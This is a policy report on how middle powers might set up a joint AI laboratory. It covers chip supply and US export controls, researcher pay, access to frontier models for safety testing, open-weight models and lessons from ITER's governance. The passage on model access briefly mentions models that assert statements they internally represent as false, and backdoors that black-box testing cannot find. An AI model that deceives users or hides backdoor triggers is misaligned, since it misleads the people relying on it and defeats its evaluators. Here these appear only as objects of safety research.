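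A group of countries has an advantage because it can build wherever power is available soonest. Germany came last of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, while Finland and Canada were just behind the United Arab Emirates and the United States. A joint laboratory that prioritised speed would therefore put its machines in Finland or Canada, while Germany paid much of the cost. The principle of fair return makes that hard to agree, because German politicians will want some of the construction and jobs at home.

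### What a supplier state can do

Owning the data centres would not free middle powers from American chipmakers. Abecassis and colleagues would let the partnership start by renting compute, but want it to avoid machines that are in other countries or that foreign companies own. If it followed this advice, an American cloud company could not cut it off by cancelling a contract, but it would still need chips from Nvidia or AMD. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that access to computing power "in practice" means American GPUs, and their plan assumes that middle powers can keep buying them. Ending that dependence would take a separate investment in chipmaking.

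The US government has already shown how it could use that position. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of AI computing power to most of the world. It exempted 18 close allies, including five of EFAI's seven founders (France, Germany, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands), but the other two, Poland and Luxembourg, would have faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the rule still clearly showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access.

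A newer rule covers the use of chips as well as their sale. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The rule shows that a supplier state can set conditions on who uses a data centre in a third country. A joint laboratory with Chinese companies among its members or users might therefore need American permission to run its own machines. The rule is aimed at China and is not evidence that the United States plans to treat European research the same way.

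The middle powers have some leverage in return through their part in the chip supply chain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that countries with even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute on their territory could do real harm by threatening to switch it off. They compare this to the power of oil exporters. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the host country, by cutting off its own users and deterring future investors, and it would not produce new chips for a joint laboratory.

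### An American-led coalition or a capacity to choose

Because of this dependence, some writers think middle powers should work more closely with the United States. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and two co-authors want a "compute coalition" of democracies, led by Washington, in which allies contribute land, electricity and capital, and American companies do much of the building. It would be a loose network without a founding treaty or a joint laboratory. Governments would speed up permits, ease cross-border investment and do safety research together. They might also negotiate better access to chips for members in return for common security standards. Phillips-Robins advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, when the department wrote the rule on export caps.

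This approach would probably bring more chips to allied countries, and sooner, than a partnership that had to build everything itself. *The Compute Coalition* gives good reasons for the United States to want it too, since American data centres face power shortages and growing local opposition. But most of the chips would belong to American companies. The paper acknowledges that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely a foreign operation, even if Kenya can tax and regulate it.

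Governments could turn some of that private capacity into public compute. The Carnegie study recommends faster approval for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. Host governments could add the condition that operators reserve some computer time for a joint laboratory. Developers might well accept, since delays cost them so much money. The laboratory would still depend on American operators.

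Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers should instead aim to preserve a choice between the United States and China. It agrees that no middle power alone can match either country and advises against pursuing self-sufficiency. But it argues that middle powers need enough capacity of their own, and that together they can keep a meaningful degree of control over their technology. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly recommends partnerships based on complementary strengths rather than an independence that middle powers cannot reach.

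A government might aim only for enough compute to run good open models for essential services if a foreign supplier cut it off, and to adapt those models to its own needs. This would take less compute than keeping up with the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues would consider this goal too modest, because they expect the gap between open and closed models to widen. Their more ambitious plan could still produce a strong model if it had good methods and the use of a large site for a few months. Staying at the frontier year after year would be much harder. They concede that members would probably have to invest significantly more to do so, and the gigafactories they were counting on are late.

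### What each form changes

A treaty organisation could have the widest membership, bringing together European countries, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India without making any of them a junior partner in an EU programme. It could also buy chips for all its members in one large order, but it would have trouble raising enough money. Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run in 2028 to cost about four times what CERN's members pay in a year. An AI body's members would have to contribute much more than CERN's members do and increase their contributions quickly, which CERN's members have never done.

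Companies can buy computing power on a scale no research body has matched. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and large cloud companies order chips from Nvidia every year. A consortium that included one of them could have a big cluster within months. Without an American member, it would start with few large clusters, so a consortium solves the compute problem mainly for governments willing to rely on American firms.

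Publicly funded bodies are best placed to pool machines that governments already own. EuroHPC does this, and under the new gigafactory rules it can agree with national authorities to buy computer time together. EFAI would do something similar. Some pooling needs no new body. In the Trillion Parameter Consortium, for example, supercomputing centres and laboratories from many countries, including the United States, work together on very large models for science and engineering.

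These public machines would be enough for several of the jobs that a joint laboratory might do. University groups often need hundreds of chips rather than hundreds of thousands. A team looking for new training methods can test most of its ideas on small models and save its GPU hours for the few that work. Abecassis and colleagues recommend many small exploratory projects alongside a few large ones.

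According to Infobae, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that safety work took 6% of the compute the company spent on AI research and development in one week of July 2026. If Anthropic was using more than about 190,000 H100 equivalents for research and development, even that 6% was more compute than EFAI's member states plan to provide in total.

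## Would it get leading researchers and access to the strongest models?

A joint laboratory with plenty of chips would still need people who know how to use them, and much of its research would depend on models that companies have built. It would have to compete for leading researchers with American companies, which pay them far more than governments do. Its access to the models would depend partly on the US government, which in 2026 began to decide which foreigners could use the strongest American ones.

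### The count of 87 researchers

Abecassis and colleagues think that, with good salaries and an inspiring project, middle powers could "call home" a large proportion of leading AI researchers, perhaps even a majority. They write that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

The figure comes from Google Scholar, where researchers can tag their profiles with a field. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people tagged "machine learning" on 25 October 2025 and counted everyone who either worked outside the United States and China or came from outside both countries. The count therefore includes a researcher who left Greece for California thirty years ago and an American who works in Toronto.

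This is a very rough measure of who might join. Abecassis and colleagues do not say how many of the 87 already work outside the two leading countries, and many of the others have jobs, homes and families in the United States. Citations also build up over a career, so the list favours people whose best-known work is old.

Carnegie China found about 2,700 conference authors outside the two countries, and they are a better starting point for recruitment. A new laboratory would need only a few hundred people, so it might find enough researchers even if few emigrants return.

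### Pay, and other reasons to move

American companies set the going rate for leading researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people got offers on that scale. If a laboratory paid 100 researchers €1.5 million each per year, it would spend €150 million a year, nearly as much as EFAI's private partners would contribute annually.

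The legal form affects how far a laboratory could try to compete.

| Form | Who sets pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental body | Member states approve a salary scale, and staff usually pay no national income tax | CERN's senior grades pay very roughly CHF 200,000 a year |
| Company consortium | Companies lend staff on their existing pay, or the joint venture sets its own | SEMATECH borrowed many of its engineers from its members |
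| Non-profit company | The board, within any limits its funders impose | OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid its research director about $1.9 million in 2016 |
| Public agency | Civil service rules, sometimes with allowances for specialists | Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and the main US federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025 |

EFAI's founders chose a non-profit company, which gives managers more freedom than a treaty body or an agency would. But the governments that own it may object to salaries many times those of their ministers. A non-profit also cannot offer shares, which make up much of what leading researchers earn at companies. OpenAI had this problem, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm partly so it could offer staff equity.

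Pay is not the only thing that attracts researchers. Britain's institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite its money and compute, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers in one place. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), by Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on where they would move, ahead of lifestyle, politics and personal ties, and the United States was the most popular destination. The survey predates the current pay boom.

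American politics may now be helping other countries recruit researchers. When the journal Nature polled its readers in March 2025, about three quarters of some 1,600 scientists who replied said they were considering leaving the United States. Most were not AI researchers, and people who wanted to leave were probably more likely to answer. AI researchers got a stronger reason to leave in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national. According to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A foreign researcher in San Francisco could therefore lose access to their employer's best model.

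Governments can also deter people from joining public bodies. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, after days in the job. A treaty or an independent board would offer some protection against such interventions.

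Researchers' recent moves to Europe are not clear evidence that a public laboratory could attract them. Yann LeCun chose Paris for AMI Labs, but the company has private investors and can offer its staff shares. American firms can also recruit in Europe without asking anyone to emigrate. OpenAI hired three Google DeepMind researchers in Zurich in late 2024, and Meta hired all three away about six months later.

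The best things a joint laboratory can offer researchers may be chips and freedom to publish. If EFAI employed 200 researchers, its planned GPU hours would give each the equivalent of 57 H100s running all year. Few university researchers have that much computing power. Researchers at frontier companies probably do, so the offer should appeal most to academics and to company staff who are tired of secrecy.

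### What researchers can do with each level of access

The laboratory would also need models to study, and the amount of access it needs depends on the research.

| Access | What researchers get | What they can study | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers from a released model | How the model behaves, and how it compares with others | Safety filters can hide what it is able to do |
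| Early testing | Answers from an unreleased model, sometimes with the filters off | Dangerous abilities, before the public can use them | Testers often get only days |
| Model weights | The model itself, or tools for examining its internal workings | What happens inside it, and how retraining changes it | Developers fear theft |
| Training details | Data, code and versions saved during training | Where a behaviour came from | Companies treat these as trade secrets |

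Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, shows why the last two levels differ. To find out whether a model represents a statement as false while telling a user that it is true, researchers have to read its activations, the patterns of activity inside the model as it produces an answer. They can do this with the weights, but not through a public interface. If they want to know which part of the training taught the model to mislead people, they also need the training data and earlier versions of the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) similarly holds that weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but usually not for those about the effects of training data.

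Safety testing can begin with less than full access to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls access "black-box" when testers can send queries and read answers, "grey-box" when they can see part of the model's inner workings, and "white-box" when they can see all of them. Black-box testers can find dangerous abilities, especially if the developer gives them a version that has not learned to refuse requests. But they can try only a tiny fraction of all possible queries, and they cannot reliably find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Grey-box testers may also retrain the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities it does not normally show.

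Evaluators need enough time with a model as well as deep access to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, Britain's institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers mostly run existing tests and cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

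Most outside testers are still near the top of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, found that they rarely, if ever, receive training data or access to a model's internals. Developers worry about theft, but Charnock and colleagues note that researchers can do some work that requires this access through a special interface or on the developer's premises. A joint laboratory could therefore ask to use a model's internals without asking for a copy.

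### Early access depends on companies and Washington

Of all governments outside the United States, Britain's has had the best access to the strongest models, through voluntary collaboration with developers. Its institute had tested more than 30 models this way by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, a programme in which about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, used Mythos to look for such flaws. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, according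 to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In the institute's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The US government then became more involved in deciding who could use such models. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed days later, and Anthropic regained permission only after weeks of negotiation. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House described participation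 as voluntary, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the companies' partner lists would need government approval from then on.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

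The request probably predated the report. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That may explain why Mythos 5.1 was missing, though Anthropic said only that no organisation outside the United States had it. The policy was less absolute than the official suggested, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

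The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had already reversed the block, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. British ministers had lobbied American officials and company executives, including at a gathering that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that people who rely on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

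This is a discouraging precedent for a joint laboratory. Britain lost access even though it is a close ally, has a well-funded institute and years of good relations with the companies, and had not broken any agreement. A laboratory with staff from twenty countries would look like a greater security risk. An order like the one in June would also bar nearly all its staff from using a model, even through the public interface.

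### What each form could obtain

If the United States joined an **intergovernmental body**, the treaty could oblige it to let the laboratory's staff examine American models. Washington would certainly want an exception for national security, and the September request shows how easily it could use one. The founders could limit the exception to a 30-day review, after which American officials would have to let the laboratory see the model. Without the United States, a treaty could only commit its members to act together, for instance by tying market access to testing, as LaForge and Orr propose.

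China has already founded a treaty organisation to spread its AI abroad, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* warns that an institution able to spread models could also ration them. Members might get easier access to Chinese models than to American ones, but they would still depend on one government.

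A **company consortium** could make access to models a condition of owning a share. The contract might require each developer to provide every new model for 20 working days before release, with tools for examining its internals, and might take away the votes of any that refused. These terms would be more precise than a treaty's, and companies that wanted to remain members would have a reason to comply. However, rivals would worry about each other's staff, because someone who has examined several companies' models may unintentionally carry ideas between them. The contract also could not make a company hand over a model that its government had told it to withhold.

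A **publicly funded body** has to get access through contracts or law, or use open-weight models. Britain's contracts are voluntary, although Narayan declined in August to rule out a legal duty to submit models for testing. The EU can rely more on law. Its code of practice commits the companies that sign it to giving independent testers "sufficient access, information, time and resources". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) says nobody has clearly defined that phrase. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to help. Scientists from EFAI could be among those experts, but they would work on the regulator's questions and under its secrecy rules, so the laboratory would not gain a general right to do research on the model.

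### Open-weight models as a substitute

A laboratory can study an open-weight model it has already downloaded without anyone's permission. How well this substitutes for access to the strongest models depends partly on how far the open-weight model lags behind them, and estimates of that gap vary.

| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
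| UK institute's estimate for cyber abilities, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 tests. Open models may do better on public questions because their developers have tuned them to those tests, or because the questions have leaked into the training data. If so, the private tests are the better guide, and the usual estimate of a lag of about four months is too low. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) reports that physicists also find open models less useful in practice for general work in theoretical physics, and warns that theorists who had to rely on them alone would be at a disadvantage.

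For most interpretability research, a six-month lag hardly matters, since researchers still understand little of what happens inside older models. Open models are also capable enough for serious work on misuse. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. But a government can't use an open model to find out whether next month's American model is safe to release.

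The supply of open models is a bigger worry than the lag. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* observed in August that Chinese laboratories provided almost all up-to-date open language models. Other governments' projects already depend on them. Japan's public AI programme helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten built on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion uses Alibaba's Qwen.

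On 16 October China proposed export controls on advanced AI. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft covers models that meet technical thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through an API, but developers might need a licence to release the weights of the strongest ones. Consultation on the draft was due to close on 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies already have to register some exports of the listed technologies in advance, although it is unclear what counts as exporting a model.

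Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the ability of new models to carry out cyberattacks. This is probably good for security, but it makes the models less useful for studying the attacks that governments fear most. A laboratory could keep using the weights it already had, but they would fall further behind the newest models every month.

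Open weights also leave out the training details. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training from the weights without the data and code. A joint laboratory could train a medium-sized model and publish the data, the code and the versions saved during training, which the leading companies do not supply. Outside researchers could then trace how a behaviour developed. EFAI's planned compute would be enough for this, and the work would suit the academics the laboratory has the best chance of hiring.

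## How fast each form can act, and who ends up in control

Companies replace frontier models so quickly that a joint laboratory could have its compute and staff in place and still start too late to be useful. Past projects suggest that the treaty itself causes little of the delay, and that what the partners are building and how they divide the work matter much more. There is still some truth in what people who compare the legal forms often assume, which is that a treaty body would be legitimate but slow and that companies would be fast but unaccountable.

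### From first agreement to first operation

| | ITER (treaty body) | Intelsat (consortium) | EuroHPC (public programme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | June 2005, on the site | August 1964 | March 2017, a declaration by seven states |
| Legal start | October 2007 | August 1964 | November 2018 |
| First operation | Planned for 2034 | June 1965, first satellite in commercial service | April 2021, first supercomputer |
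| Time from agreement to operation | About 29 years | 10 months | About 4 years |

The comparison is unfair to ITER, which is building a fusion reactor nearly ten times larger than any before it. EuroHPC bought supercomputers from manufacturers that already made them, and Intelsat's manager, Comsat, had ordered the first satellite before governments signed any agreement.

ITER's treaty formalities took little of the 29 years. The seven parties signed in November 2006, and the treaty came into force 11 months later. CERN's founders signed their convention in 1953 and had an accelerator running in 1957, so they were about as quick as EuroHPC.

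Intelsat was quick partly because its temporary agreement took effect as soon as governments signed it. An AI body could start work under a similar agreement while its members negotiated the full treaty. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposed models, notes that small clubs such as the G7 can often move faster because their members already agree on much. It also notes that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. If a body starts quickly, though, its first members may make the big technical choices before anyone else has a vote, as Comsat did at Intelsat.

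Even Intelsat was slow compared with AI development. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, had Mythos 5 in use by June and released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. At that pace, a company goes through about four versions in ten months. ITER's governing council normally meets twice a year, and a laboratory that needed such a council's approval to examine each new model would miss some of them. The director would need authority to approve these examinations alone, within limits the members had set in advance.

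A single company can move much faster than any of these bodies. Elon Musk's xAI says it built its first large cluster, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. It also ran gas turbines there without air permits, arguing that temporary equipment did not need them, and local residents had little chance to object beforehand. A consortium would probably lose some of this speed, because its member companies would have to agree before acting.

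### Why ITER is late

ITER's members are the EU (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe agreed to supply about 45.5% of the original procurement and the others about 9.1% each. According to ITER, the members deliver about 90% of this as finished components and other goods rather than cash.

ITER's original plan was to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020. Its *Press Conference Summary* (2024) describes how the latest plan, the 2024 baseline, differs from the previous one.

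| Milestone | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief low-energy test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's main goal was delayed by four years. Its first operation was delayed by nine, but that matters less because the test planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the new delay will cost an extra €5 billion.

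The US Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) puts ITER's estimated total cost at about $18 billion in 2006 and $27 billion in 2014, both in 2023 dollars, with another $5.4 billion added since. (Its summary uses a lower series that starts at $10 billion.) Nobody can give an exact figure because, as Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* explains, each member pays for its own components, and the cost depends on that member's wages, materials and currency.

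ITER blames its delays on the pandemic, the difficulty of making components for the first time, quality problems and overoptimistic planning. The Congressional Research Service adds the division of components among several partners. The components were divided to give members a fair return, in work, on their contributions. Members wanted their own industries to learn how to build the difficult parts, and the 2005 law authorising American participation required the US share of high-technology components to be at least proportionate to its payment. Fair return also helped to settle where to build the reactor. According to the European Commission, when Japan gave up its bid to host it, Euratom gave Japan part of Europe's planned share of the work, worth about 10% of construction costs, and accepted more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would have justified.

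Paying in kind slows the project in several steps:

1. The members divide up the components, often splitting a single one. ITER lists five members that make parts of the reactor's inner lining and six that make parts of its magnets.
2. The central organisation writes the specifications and signs a "procurement arrangement" with an agency in the member's own territory. It has signed nearly 100 of these.
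3. The agency invites bids and signs a contract with a manufacturer. The central organisation has no contract with the factory, so it has to go through the agency to change anything.
4. If two factories make matching parts, each has to develop and test its own methods.
5. A change to one part often forces changes to others. The organisation then has to negotiate with several agencies, which argue about who should pay.
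6. A late part holds up assembly, and the members that delivered on time have to wait.

All of this happened with the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion takes place. Europe was originally going to make seven of the vessel's nine sectors and South Korea two. In *Pull together for fusion*, written soon after he became ITER's director-general in 2015, Bigot complained that the two contractors used different techniques and tolerances, although the central organisation had to fit the pieces together. Constant negotiation over changes had already cost tens of millions of euros.

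Bigot thought it was too late to change who made the vessel, but Korea's share rose to four sectors in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors*. Korea made the extra two under a direct contract with the central organisation. It had signed for its first two in November 2008, and its last sector left for the site 16 years later, according to ITER's *4th Korean vacuum vessel sector delivered*. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported the arrival of Europe's last sector in October.

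As a formal check on ITER's managers, the treaty requires an independent assessment every two years. The 2013 assessment called decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented". Bigot took the job on condition that he had authority over the whole project, and he set up a board where the central managers and the national agencies met every month. He also asked for a reserve fund, because a director who has to ask seven governments for money cannot solve problems quickly.

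The project has done better under its new plan. ITER (2025) reported after a council meeting that it was somewhat ahead of schedule and below planned spending in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 it installed the sixth of nine sector modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). So good management is possible under split procurement, though the schedule was easier to beat because it had just been extended by years.

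### Would an AI laboratory have the same trouble?

An international AI laboratory would mostly avoid ITER's delays if its members paid in cash. One buyer could order standard chips under one contract, so the laboratory would not have to fit together custom parts made in Korea and Italy, as ITER has had to. If a tenth of the chips came late, the laboratory could start with the rest, whereas ITER cannot run with one of the nine sections of its vacuum vessel missing. Securing electricity and permits would still be slow, but this delays companies as well.

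Contributions of computer time would cause some of the same problems ITER had. EFAI's founders plan to contribute GPU hours on several public machines. Italy's Leonardo uses Nvidia chips and Finland's LUMI uses AMD chips, so engineers would have to adapt and test their software for both. Each centre also has its own queue, security rules and maintenance days. Even if the states delivered every hour they promised, the laboratory might be unable to use enough of them at once.

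States might also divide the research to ensure fair return, with one country preparing the training data, another training the model and a third testing it. A fault in the data might appear only during training, and the two teams would then argue about whose budget should pay for another run. The Centre for Future Generations' plan for one central team, with other programmes spread across Europe, would avoid most of this.

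Fair return, in which each member's firms win contracts in proportion to what it contributes, is nearly impossible for hardware. Most of the money for chips would go to American designers and their Taiwanese manufacturer, whoever paid. European governments could expect contracts for buildings, cooling and power, but those would go mainly to firms near the site. Paying in cash would be faster, but harder to defend in parliament because much of the money would go abroad. ITER's members have put up with its delays partly because so much of their money stays at home.

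A member that promises a component is committed to finishing it, even if the cost rises. The Congressional Research Service reports that the estimated cost of the American share of the ITER fusion project rose from $2.1–3.2 billion in 2008 to $6.5 billion, all in 2023 dollars. It can also be hard to tell whether a partner that contributes in kind has fallen behind. China and the United States agreed to the same share, but by the end of 2024 China had earned about 190,000 of ITER's accounting units for its components and the United States about 110,000, according to ITER (2025). Some of that gap comes from different delivery dates.

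### The largest payer

ITER's voting rules protect small members well. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires members to agree unanimously on the director-general, the total budget, changes to cost shares and new members. India can therefore block a budget that Europe supports. On most other questions, members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions.

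Votes are of limited use against a member that stops paying. The ITER treaty came into force in October 2007. That December, Congress cut the $160 million in American funding planned for the 2008 financial year by more than four fifths. ITER survived because the United States was responsible for only about a tenth of the project. A member that paid half of an AI laboratory's costs could get its way just by hinting that it might cut its funding.

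The usual remedy is to cap any one member's share of the costs, as CERN's original convention did at 25%, but a cap can reduce the laboratory's budget. If one country would pay €6 billion a year and the others €4 billion between them, the budget without a cap would be €10 billion. With a 25% cap, the others' €4 billion has to make up three quarters of the total, so the budget falls to about €5.3 billion. The founders could instead ask the largest member to pay several years in advance, which would preserve the full budget but be unpopular with that member's finance ministry.

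### The host state

France has more practical power over ITER than most members do, although it takes part through Euratom and is not a member itself. The treaty gives the organisation immunities but requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, public health, licensing and security. In early 2022 the French regulator briefly halted assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding. In June 2026 ITER welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the vacuum vessel from some pressure-equipment rules, which will save time and money (ITER, 2026).

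An AI laboratory's host could have similar power through electricity supply, data protection and national security law. A good host agreement would list the laws that apply, set deadlines for permits, guarantee electricity and forbid officials to copy model weights during an inspection. If a laboratory with legal immunity caused a serious data leak, however, people harmed by it might be unable to sue, and the national regulator might not be allowed in. ITER has general immunity but must follow local safety law. That is a sensible compromise to copy, even though it lets the host stop work.

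A second site in another country would give the laboratory somewhere to go if its host turned hostile. But the laboratory would have to pay for two teams and two power connections, and neither site could do the largest training runs alone unless the founders bought far more chips.

### The suppliers of chips and cloud services

Under the ITER treaty, members need not transfer equipment or technology if their own export control laws forbid it. If an AI treaty had the same clause, the United States could join the laboratory and vote on its budget, yet still block exports of chips to it.

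Russia's position in ITER shows how a supplier can keep its power even when its partners would rather do without it. Russia makes parts of the magnets, among other things. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's dilemma over relying on Russian expertise and technology despite sanctioning Russia. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, says no member's contribution is indispensable but finding replacements could cause delays, according to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian account of an Economist article.

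Buying chips from several suppliers would help an AI laboratory if one company raised its prices or ended a contract. But the laboratory would get smaller discounts, need engineers who could run its software on each type of chip, and struggle to use the different chips together in one training run. Having two American suppliers would not protect it from an American export ban. To guard against a ban, the founders would need a licence covering several years of purchases before they chose a site. The US government would want something in return, probably a say in who could use the machines.

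The laboratory could negotiate a long notice period with a cloud company, and the right to keep its machines running while it moved. The company would charge more for these terms because it could not rent the chips to a higher-paying customer during that time.

### The people who understand the work

A council can vote against its engineers, but it will rarely do so if only they understand the machine. In 2023 Barabaschi said ITER had lost the knowledge of how to design and integrate such a facility and needed to bring back some retired people, according to Energy Connects' *World’s Biggest Fusion-Energy Project Searches for Lost Memory* (2023). The treaty may have made this worse by limiting each staff appointment to five years. National agencies and their contractors also hold much of the expertise. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that EU auditors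 have criticised Europe's agency for "disproportionate use of external service providers".

In an AI laboratory, the danger would come mainly from borrowed staff. Suppose a company lends the 30 engineers who keep the cluster working. They may be honest, but they will tend to recommend the methods and equipment they know, and the director will be unable to tell whether a cheaper alternative would work. If the company recalls them, training stops. ITER had a similar problem in its early years, when the deputies who ran its main departments also represented their governments.

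The remedy is a permanent technical team that works only for the laboratory, documents what it does and can run the cluster without the lenders. ITER's treaty, like CERN's, forbids staff to take instructions from governments, and an AI body could extend the rule to instructions from companies. A team of 50 at €500,000 each would cost €25 million a year, which is affordable for a large laboratory but a lot for a small safety institute. The team would also have power of its own, so the laboratory's members would need outside experts to check its advice periodically, as ITER's treaty provides for ITER's management.

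### What happens when a member leaves

| | Treaty, as in ITER | Shareholders' agreement | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Stay with the organisation and pass to the host state at the end | Stay if the venture owns them, leave if a member only lends them | Usually stay with the recipient, on the funder's conditions |
| Staff | Seconded staff can return home, direct employees serve out their contracts | Borrowed staff return to their company | Jobs last as long as the money |
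| Model weights | Existing licences would probably continue | Depends on the contract | Recipient usually owns them, and the funder may have a right to use them |

The ITER treaty makes leaving expensive. No member could give notice in the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction. If it leaves once the reactor is running, it must also help pay to dismantle it. Euratom, as host, may not withdraw at all. But the treaty does little about members that stay and don't pay. Disputes go to consultation and mediation, and to arbitration only if the parties agree, so when the United States cut its funding in 2007, the other members had no rule they could enforce quickly.

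Shareholders' agreements are usually stricter. Under Intelsat's permanent agreements, a member that was three months late with a capital payment automatically lost its rights. If it still had not paid after three more months, the others could treat it as having left. An AI consortium could add a rule that reduces a defaulting company's shareholding. This would deter a small investor, but not a company that supplied the consortium's chips and could withdraw them. The consortium should therefore own its essential machines, or have the right to keep renting them for a year at a fixed price. A departing company's engineers would take what they had learned with them, and in California, where many AI firms are based, courts rarely enforce promises not to work for a rival.

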